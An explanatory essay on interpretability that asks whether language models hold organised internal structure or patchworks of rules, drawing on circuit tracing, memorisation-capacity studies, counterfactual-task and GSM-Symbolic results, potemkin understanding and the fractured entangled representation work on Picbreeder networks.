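# Are deep learning systems simpler inside than they appear, and how could we measure it?

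## What does it mean for a network to be rich inside?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers choose the layout of the units, a goal such as predicting the next word of a text, and a procedure that adjusts the connections until the network does well at that goal. They don't write the rules the network follows. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The resulting network may translate or write code, and its makers can read every number in it but can't say how it does this.

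Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn. Its roots go back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found that early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued what they could read out of networks' internal states, such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Since 2020 much of the field has tried to work out the algorithms that networks run.

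A fluent answer might come from a large, orderly internal model of the subject or from a loose collection of special-purpose rules that happen to cover the cases people try. Following one sentence through a network helps show how we could tell the difference.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model is a network that predicts text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed the sentence with "Austin".

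The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "Dallas" and "capital". The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activations together form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

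Each step depends on the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's output feeds into another. A weight of zero cuts the connection. The standard way to set the weights is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of text, measures how far the model's probabilities were from the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the next token was "Austin" and the model gave it a probability of 2 percent, the shift raises that probability a little. The error depends only on the output, so any internal arrangement that produces the same probabilities has the same error.

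A person could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or could skip Texas after often seeing "Dallas" and "Austin" together. To find out which the model did, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable stand-in for its MLP parts, with 30 million units in all, and traced which units fed which as it processed the sentence about Dallas. One group of units responded to Texas. The researchers then suppressed that group in the original model and switched on a California group, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The answer changed to "Sacramento". The Texas step therefore contributed to the answer, though the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples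 from these successes.

This experiment illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The Texas pattern is a **representation**, a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later parts of the network can use. A **feature** is a property of the input, such as "concerns Texas", that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers use the term loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists some who call a single neuron or a component of a circuit a feature. A **circuit** is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation, such as the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Swapping Texas for California is a **causal intervention**, which means changing or removing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output.

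A **probe** is a small model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a probe that uses the first hidden layer of a translation network to tell whether the input was English or French. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

### Amount, organisation and use

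Calling a network "rich inside" can mean several things, and comparing two small programs is enough to distinguish them. Both programs add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and they always give the same answers. One uses the school method of adding the units, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. The other looks up each answer in a table covering all 10,000 possible pairs.

The **amount** is how many distinct things a system encodes. The table has 10,000 entries, far more than the school method, which needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

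**Organisation** is whether one mechanism handles all cases of the same thing and whether independent things are kept separate. The table is poorly organised because it stores 37 + 48 and 48 + 37 as two unrelated facts, and no part of it corresponds to carrying. Deleting the school method's instruction to carry from the units to the tens breaks the 4,500 sums, out of 10,000, that use it, while deleting a table entry breaks only one. The table also has no entry for 100 + 1, whereas the school method needs only another column.

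Someone who watched the table program add and credited it with a grasp of arithmetic would overestimate how organised it is and underestimate how many parts it has. The program is less rich than it appears if richness means organisation, but not if it means the number of parts. A claim that a neural network is less rich than it appears can't really be checked unless it specifies which sense is meant.

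**Use** is how much of what a system encodes affects its behaviour. Suppose someone pads the table with 10,000 products that no instruction ever reads. The amount doubles, but the behaviour doesn't change. Neural networks can contain similar padding. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) adds units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These units respond to the input, and a probe could read information from them, but they send no signal to later units. The paper also duplicates units and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, which again leaves the network's function unchanged. Here every copy contributes to the output, yet the network encodes nothing new, so counting active units is a poor way to measure even amount.

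Different tools test different senses of richness. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that has moved through three questions. The first was whether a network encodes a property, which a probe can address. The second was whether a component causes a behaviour, which requires an intervention, and the third was which algorithm links input and output, which requires circuit analysis. These methods roughly test amount, use and organisation, respectively. Probes are the loosest match, because a probe checks for one property chosen in advance and does not count the others.

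### Why output alone cannot settle the matter

The two adding programs give identical answers within the range 0 to 99, so no test of those answers can distinguish them. Yetman points out that a look-up table can compute anything a structured procedure can compute over a finite set of inputs. Success on unfamiliar problems is evidence against pure look-up, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but it does not prove any particular mechanism. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she had failed, that would not show she lacked a map, because the road might have been closed.

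For neural networks the freedom can be written down. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, whose output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input vector, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The hidden activations are h = W₁x. Now choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁, and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, in which Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so it is what it was before. The hidden activations have become Qh, the old ones rotated, stretched or sheared. Braun and colleagues derived the complete set of weights that solve a given task in such a network. To show how much room there is, they picked a solution whose hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. They then took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations into a picture of two elephants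 while every predicted label on the training set stayed the same.

Training may well favour tidier solutions, and the same analysis gives some support for this. In linear networks, the task alone determines the similarity structure among hidden activations in the solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights. But solutions that are accurate on new data or robust to noisy inputs need not have this structure, and those are the two properties people most often check from outside.

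Ordinary training also produces variety. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to read a sequence one item at a time and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of groups of hidden units with those from a different input, to find the smallest group that reliably switched the network's answer to the one for that input. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

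They also built two systems that have identical input-output probabilities at a fixed delay. One feeds signals back among four noisy units, and the other passes them along a chain. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can favour one system over the other. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Looking inside is therefore necessary, though it may not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm passed the standard causal test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026)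 reports findings that suggest the ambiguity persists in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This ambiguity undermines a claim to have found the one circuit behind a behaviour, but a narrower claim, such as that a Texas step affects the answer, can still hold when several circuit diagrams fit.

### When does a pattern count as a representation?

A pattern may correlate with something without standing for it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the most permissive definition of representation, under which correlation is enough. Heart rate tracks excitement, so by this definition it represents excitement. The hidden layers of every network also trivially represent its input. Under this definition a representation can never be wrong, because a state that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces represents "face or outlet".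 Stricter definitions require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format other parts can read, or that the state affect what the system does.

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks the word "representation" is used so loosely that it has lost its meaning. In a passage that Yetman quotes, he complains that a theory of representation has turned into a theory of whatever is causally relevant to processing, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook".

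Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* that the states inside artificial networks are legitimate representations. He starts from a photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible grey levels each. That allows 256 to the power of 1,542,984 different images of the same size. No system could store a response to each, so he concludes that anything that copes with the visual world must have internal states that reflect how the world is structured. This is a good argument against a giant table of images, but a much weaker one for orderly internal structure, because a patchwork of local rules, each exploiting some regularity, also avoids storing every image.

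Yetman tries to answer Ramsey's complaint with a stricter test. A state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and the printer's ink, but it doesn't represent the ink to a driver, because the driver's route never depends on the ink. The evidence that the Texas pattern plays a causal role looks strong, because swapping the pattern changed the answer to the capital one would predict. If a simple probe can read a pattern but removing the pattern makes no difference, it meets the first two conditions, but there is no evidence that it meets the other two.

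None of this requires the network to have a mind, although the word "representation" may suggest one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that as models become more capable, discussions of representation sometimes shift from engineering to the philosophy of mental representation. Baker and colleagues prefer to keep several concepts of representation, each suited to its own research, rather than decide what "really" counts as one. For measuring richness, a middle definition works best, in which a network represents whatever information its later parts *can* use. This definition excludes the heart rate, and interventions can then measure whether the network actually uses the information.

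## Why might fluent output overstate what is inside?

When someone explains something clearly, listeners assume that the speaker understands it, and they are usually right. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have given several reasons not to assume the same of machines. Some of these reasons come from thought experiments about machines nobody could build, and others from mistakes that working language models made.

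### A machine that converses by look-up

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Block imagined programmers who write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one side gives sensible replies. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

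Such a machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His machine resembles the table of 10,000 sums. It has an immense number of entries but almost no organisation, and its replies about Dallas have nothing in common with its replies about Oakland.

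Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle. For a question about actual networks, size matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens (about 15 English words) is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

How much can a network store? Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to pick out one of 2,048 equally likely tokens, so a whole sequence carries 704 bits. After training, the researchers worked out how many bits someone would still need to write the sequences down with the model's help. A token to which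 the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero for a memorised token and 11 for an unknown one. The difference is what the model has stored:

bits memorised = bits in the data − bits still needed given the model

This total rose as the researchers enlarged the data set, then levelled off. The plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

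At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 450 gigabytes. But the largest model in the random-token tests had 20 million parameters, so this figure is a 50,000-fold extrapolation. Other methods also give different rates. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter after a model had seen each made-up fact 1,000 times, and 0.7 after they rounded the weights to 4 bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter from a test with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4.

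The look-up table would be too small at any of these rates. Even if each entry held only the next token, at about 16 bits, 450 gigabytes would hold only about 225 billion entries. Most of the 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, more than 400 million times as many as the table could hold.

Even if a model is not a lookup table, it could still be a patchwork of local rules, as in Poldrack's argument about images. 450 gigabytes could hold a billion rules of 450 bytes each. One rule might raise the probability of "Austin" whenever "capital" and a Texan city appear close together, and another might make verbs agree with their subjects. Each rule would apply to many prompts, and several could apply at once.

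Morris and colleagues give some reason to expect that models contain more than stored examples. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, the models memorised less of particular passages and predicted new text better. One theory they mention is that a model with no room left has to share information between examples. The shared information could be a general procedure, but it could also be a spelling pattern or a stock phrase.

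### The octopus, the parrot and the reader

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well, and when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, vague praise may still pass. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can make out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

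Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained on form alone can't learn this relation. If they are right, the octopus doesn't know what bears are, but it isn't necessarily simple inside. It could have a detailed and orderly internal model of how the islanders' words depend on one another, and use all of it, without meeting Bender and Koller's definition of understanding.

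The octopus story also includes the prediction that an unfamiliar request will expose the octopus. How soon this happens depends on what the octopus has overheard. Two islanders' chat contains little about fending off bears, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides, physics textbooks and fiction. People wrote those texts about the world, so the texts reflect much of its structure.

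*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this line of criticism its slogan. Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data, but it also describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. It argues that readers supply the coherence they see in the output. People understand one another by working out what a speaker intends, and they do this automatically, even when a text has no speaker.

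ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used keyword rules to turn people's statements back into questions, yet some people confided in it. Current chatbots invite the same response more strongly. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points to their fluency and their use of "I", and describes another view, in which language models are a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press. On that view, the clarity of an answer about tides comes from the people who wrote about tides.

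A sympathetic reader adds less to a model's apparent ability when the output can be tested another way, such as by running a program or checking a sum. The contribution of the training text is harder to remove. Learning from human writing doesn't by itself show that a model has less inside than it appears to, because pupils learn arithmetic from textbooks too. Better evidence is whether the model has stored the particular answer. As The Yale Review recounts, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems.

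Other researchers looked for stored answers and didn't find them. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) trained Google's PaLM model further on technical text, after which it solved about half of a set of competition mathematics problems. They searched the training text for the 100 problems it did best on and found no trace of them. They also changed the wording and numbers of problems, and the scores stayed about the same.

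### Successes next to failures

In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks. The Yale Review notes that this pattern is a poor guide to AI systems, whose abilities are "jagged". Several groups have used this unevenness as evidence about how the systems are organised inside. If one mechanism handles all cases of a task, changing an incidental detail should make little difference to performance.

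Addition in an unfamiliar base is a good example. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 65 is 103. The school method still works if you carry at nine instead of ten, but a list of base-10 sums is useless. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, keeping the reasoning in each task the same but changing a background rule. They also checked whether the model understood the new rule by asking an easier question, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when the researchers told it to think step by step.

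| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule, % correct | Changed rule, % correct | Easier check, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
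| Deduction from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had lost almost all its advantage over guessing. Familiarity seems to explain part of the pattern, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10.

But the same experiments suggest that GPT-4's failures understate what it had learned. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples before the question, base-9 accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The weights don't change while a model reads a prompt, so the network must already have contained most of what the task required, even though it failed to use it when given only the instruction. Changing a task also didn't always lower accuracy. PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, scored 84% on placing objects with the usual compass and 91% with the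 compass turned by 180 degrees.

Difficulty also complicates the comparison, since people would be slower and less accurate in base 9 too. Wu and colleagues accept this, but think people could find the right answers given enough time. They also found that the versions of a task GPT-4 did better on under the usual rules were the ones it did better on under the changed rules, and they take this as a sign of some transferable skill. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

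Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, from Gemma 2B, with about two billion parameters, to OpenAI's o1-preview. Most scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

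These drops are weaker evidence than they look. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them statistically significant, but Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued for a test that also allows for chance variation in the original 100 scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under those assumptions.

Adding a clause that has no bearing on the answer had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across all such problems, the extra clauses lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18%.

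School math problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model might subtract the kiwis because it has learned to expect every number to matter, not because it can't reason about the problem. If so, showing it examples with irrelevant details should correct the error. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two models eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause. Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

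When the researchers instead added two clauses that affected the answer, Phi-3-mini's accuracy dropped to 37.5%, while o1-preview scored 94%, slightly above its result on the simpler versions. Some language models, but not all, therefore do much worse on longer problems.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to explain why exams designed for people may mislead when used to test machines.

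Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts strings into valid and invalid uses of the concept, with f* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will catch the error. A minimal set of such questions is called a keystone. Any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on the keystone must be f*. A language model may have interpretations that no person would have, so it can answer every keystone question correctly but still misuse the concept elsewhere. They call this failure potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

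"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, and the 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing between two options.

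These results suggest poor internal organisation, with one mechanism for reciting the definition of a haiku and another for writing one. They don't establish it, because the tasks also require other skills. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables, and a language model receives text as tokens, which needn't match syllables. The comparison with people is also weakly supported. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but many teachers have met students who can recite a definition without being able to use it.

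Two further tests were meant to show whether the models' concepts conflict with one another. In the first, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified its own work. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. In the second, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its answers, and the researchers counted how often it disagreed with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of disagreement of any model, at 0.36, while o3-mini's was 0.66. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, they should rank the models more similarly.

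### What happened to the failures

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and later models score far higher on several other well-known tests that exposed weaknesses in earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best language model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released it in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected and slightly smaller set.

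The gains since the early scores show that language models can do such tasks. They are also evidence against recall of stored answers, since a player can't look up the rules of a game it has never seen. They are much weaker evidence about whether a network uses a general procedure or a patchwork of local rules. A developer could raise a score by training a network with one better mechanism or with many more local rules that leave fewer gaps. Likewise, the addition table would pass a test that included 100 + 1 once someone added that entry.

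The ARC results also show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages what it keeps from earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the foundation measured 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A reader who saw only one of these scores might have blamed the network for failures that better record-keeping removed, or credited it with work that the harness did.

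Neither benchmark includes the base-9 sums or the kiwi problems, so we can't tell from these gains whether the newest models still make those mistakes.

### Shallow patterns, deep patterns and "just autocomplete"

The same uncertainty is central to a dispute among people who study the risks of advanced AI. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated how far a system could get on what they called shallow patterns, which are regularities that each work in a narrow range of cases. Yudkowsky used "deep patterns" to mean something like general machinery for searching through possibilities to find one that gets a good result, which would be useful in any field.

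Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 ran on an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that adding more layers would be enough to make it a general intelligence. He expected deep patterns to carry over between fields whether or not anyone wanted them to, just as a system trained to drive red cars well would also be able to drive blue ones. He argued that proving theorems and getting things done in the world have more in common than people suppose. Ngo thought an AI could go far beyond human ability in mathematics without any goals about the outside world. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

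Yudkowsky's one exception was that a shallow system might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach if it had memorised enough patterns and searched hard enough. Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. Both could therefore accept an AI that is excellent at mathematics, so a near-perfect FrontierMath score doesn't show which of them was right about how such an AI works inside.

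Other people object to calling a language model "just" autocomplete, a look-up table or a pattern matcher. Each description is partly true, since the models learn by predicting the next token and memorise a lot. But "just" adds an untested claim about what the network can't be doing. The training goal doesn't determine the mechanism. Similarly, evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who care about friendship and status and who use contraception. A network trained to predict the next token in pages of worked sums can reduce its error by memorising common sums, and can reduce it further by learning to add.

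"Pattern matching" is an especially vague label. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models match patterns instead of reasoning formally, but they say the matching goes beyond memorised words and can involve more abstract reasoning steps. If "carry when the units pass nine" counts as a pattern, the school method of addition is pattern matching too. How dismissive the label is depends on how many patterns the network needs and how many cases each covers.

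## Can two networks with the same output differ inside?

Braun and colleagues chose weights deliberately to draw their two elephants, which shows what a network could contain but not what training tends to produce. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. Visitors to a website had bred the first network by repeatedly picking the pictures they liked. The researchers then trained the second with SGD to copy the first one's output. The units that produce the skull look different in the two networks.

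Kumar and colleagues doubt that good representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power, a belief they call "representational optimism". Their **fractured entangled representation (FER)** hypothesis predicts that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to leave a network badly organised, even when its output is right. A representation is fractured when the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, each of which works only in some contexts. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect one another, as when the units that change a person's hair colour in a generated image also change the leaves in the background. The opposite ideal is a **unified factored representation (UFR)**, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. The paper compares FER to a program full of copied code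 and special cases, and UFR to one that defines each function once and reuses it.

### Networks that draw pictures

Both skulls come from compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which Kenneth Stanley, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 2007. A CPPN outputs the hue, saturation and brightness of one pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y (each from −1 to 1), its distance from the centre, and a constant. To draw a picture, a program runs the network once per pixel, which is 65,536 times for a 256-by-256-pixel picture.

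Each CPPN draws only one picture, unlike the image generators people use today. The picture shows the network's output for every input, with one pixel per input. You can also make an image of a hidden unit's complete behaviour by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there, with red for low values and blue for high. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs for a person to look at.

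A unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a fixed function to the total. Most networks use one simple function throughout, but CPPNs mix several, including sine waves and this bell-shaped curve:

Gaussian(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

The curve is symmetric around zero, so it gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive the horizontal position only through this unit, they get the same value at matching points on the left and right, so this single unit makes the whole picture symmetric. A sine unit can produce a repeating pattern in the same way.

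### How people bred the skull

The website, Picbreeder, opened in 2008. It showed each visitor 15 pictures, and the visitor chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing weights, adding units or connections, and combining the networks of different parents. NEAT starts with very small networks, which grow over the generations. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to continue breeding from. Picbreeder set no target, so a visitor who was trying to improve an egg could switch to breeding teapots if one of the pictures looked like a teapot.

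The skull's earlier versions were saved, and a left-right symmetric pattern appeared among them between the 20th and 36th iterations. The pattern then became something like a face with eyes and a mouth, and later came to resemble a skull. Kumar and colleagues think this order explains much of what they found inside the network. Once a network has symmetry, later changes build on it, whereas a network that learns the two halves separately would have to learn afterwards that they are the same.

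### How SGD copied it

NEAT's networks are irregular, and a connection may skip over many units. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network random weights and tried to retrain it with SGD, all three attempts got stuck far from the target, so they converted it into an ordinary layered network. They sorted the units so that each came after the units it depends on, then grouped them into layers. If a unit in layer 2 fed one in layer 7, for example, they added relay units in layers 3 to 6 to pass its value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original.

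The conversion guarantees that the layered design can hold the evolved solution, which makes it fairer to compare that solution with the one SGD finds. Kumar and colleagues gave the layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reduce the average squared difference between its colours and the skull's. Each step used every pixel, so this version of SGD had none of the random sampling that "stochastic" refers to.

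In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different units correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD copy, the hidden units show fine, irregular patterns. Their two sides don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output, which shows the symmetric skull. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder gave similar results. The evolved apple network builds the stem and the body separately and combines them later, while its SGD copy mixes them from the start.

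Kumar and colleagues say the evolved network "knows" that the skull is symmetric, meaning that its weights hold most of the information about the two sides once and use it for both, just as DNA doesn't need separate instructions for a left and a right hand. This claim is about how the network is organised and doesn't depend on whether a network can know anything.

### Changing one weight at a time

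A V-shaped graph shows why shared and separate pieces behave differently. Both of these functions give the distance of x from zero:

p(x) = w·|x|, with w = 1

q(x) = a·max(−x, 0) + b·max(x, 0), with a = b = 1

The function p uses one piece for both arms of the V, and q uses a separate piece for each. Raising w to 1.5 in p makes both arms steeper and keeps the V symmetric, while raising a to 1.5 in q makes only the left arm steeper. So q is fractured. It isn't entangled, because each piece affects only its own arm. If the pieces overlapped and partly cancelled out, changing one would distort both arms.

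Kumar and colleagues did the same with the skulls, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture, a test they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened, and another made an eye wink, which broke the symmetry but left the rest of the skull intact. In the SGD copy, the changes distorted the whole picture and almost always broke its symmetry. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the SGD copy, weights that altered the apple's size also altered its stem, and the stem's colour changed with the background.

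A weight sweep is an intervention, and it reveals a difference between the networks that the finished skull images can't show. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the FER hypothesis as the claim that two representations can be identical in everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention.

The SGD copy has more distinct patterns than the evolved network, which has only 24 among its units, excluding repeats in the relay units. Kumar and colleagues give no figure for the copy, but they describe it as having far more new patterns than it needs. The copy also depends on its patterns, since changing any of the weights they varied distorted the skull. Its defect is therefore in how the patterns are organised, rather than in their number or use. In this it resembles the addition table, which had 10,000 entries but no procedure for carrying. However,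 counting distinct patterns is a crude way to measure how much a network encodes. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU, the standard activation function, many units drew skull shapes covered in fine ripples that cancelled out by the end. Such ripples raise the count without encoding anything more about skulls.

### How fair is the comparison?

Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, so they may have favoured ones that supported their case. They say they chose sweeps that showed each network at its best and were still typical of the rest, and they released every sweep for all three pictures. But they judged by eye whether a change was meaningful and didn't score the sweeps. They also examined only three of the thousands of pictures on Picbreeder. They cite a broader 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and two of their own co-authors, Stanley and Jeff Clune, which found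 that Picbreeder networks commonly had separate controls for features such as an apple's size and the angle of its stem.

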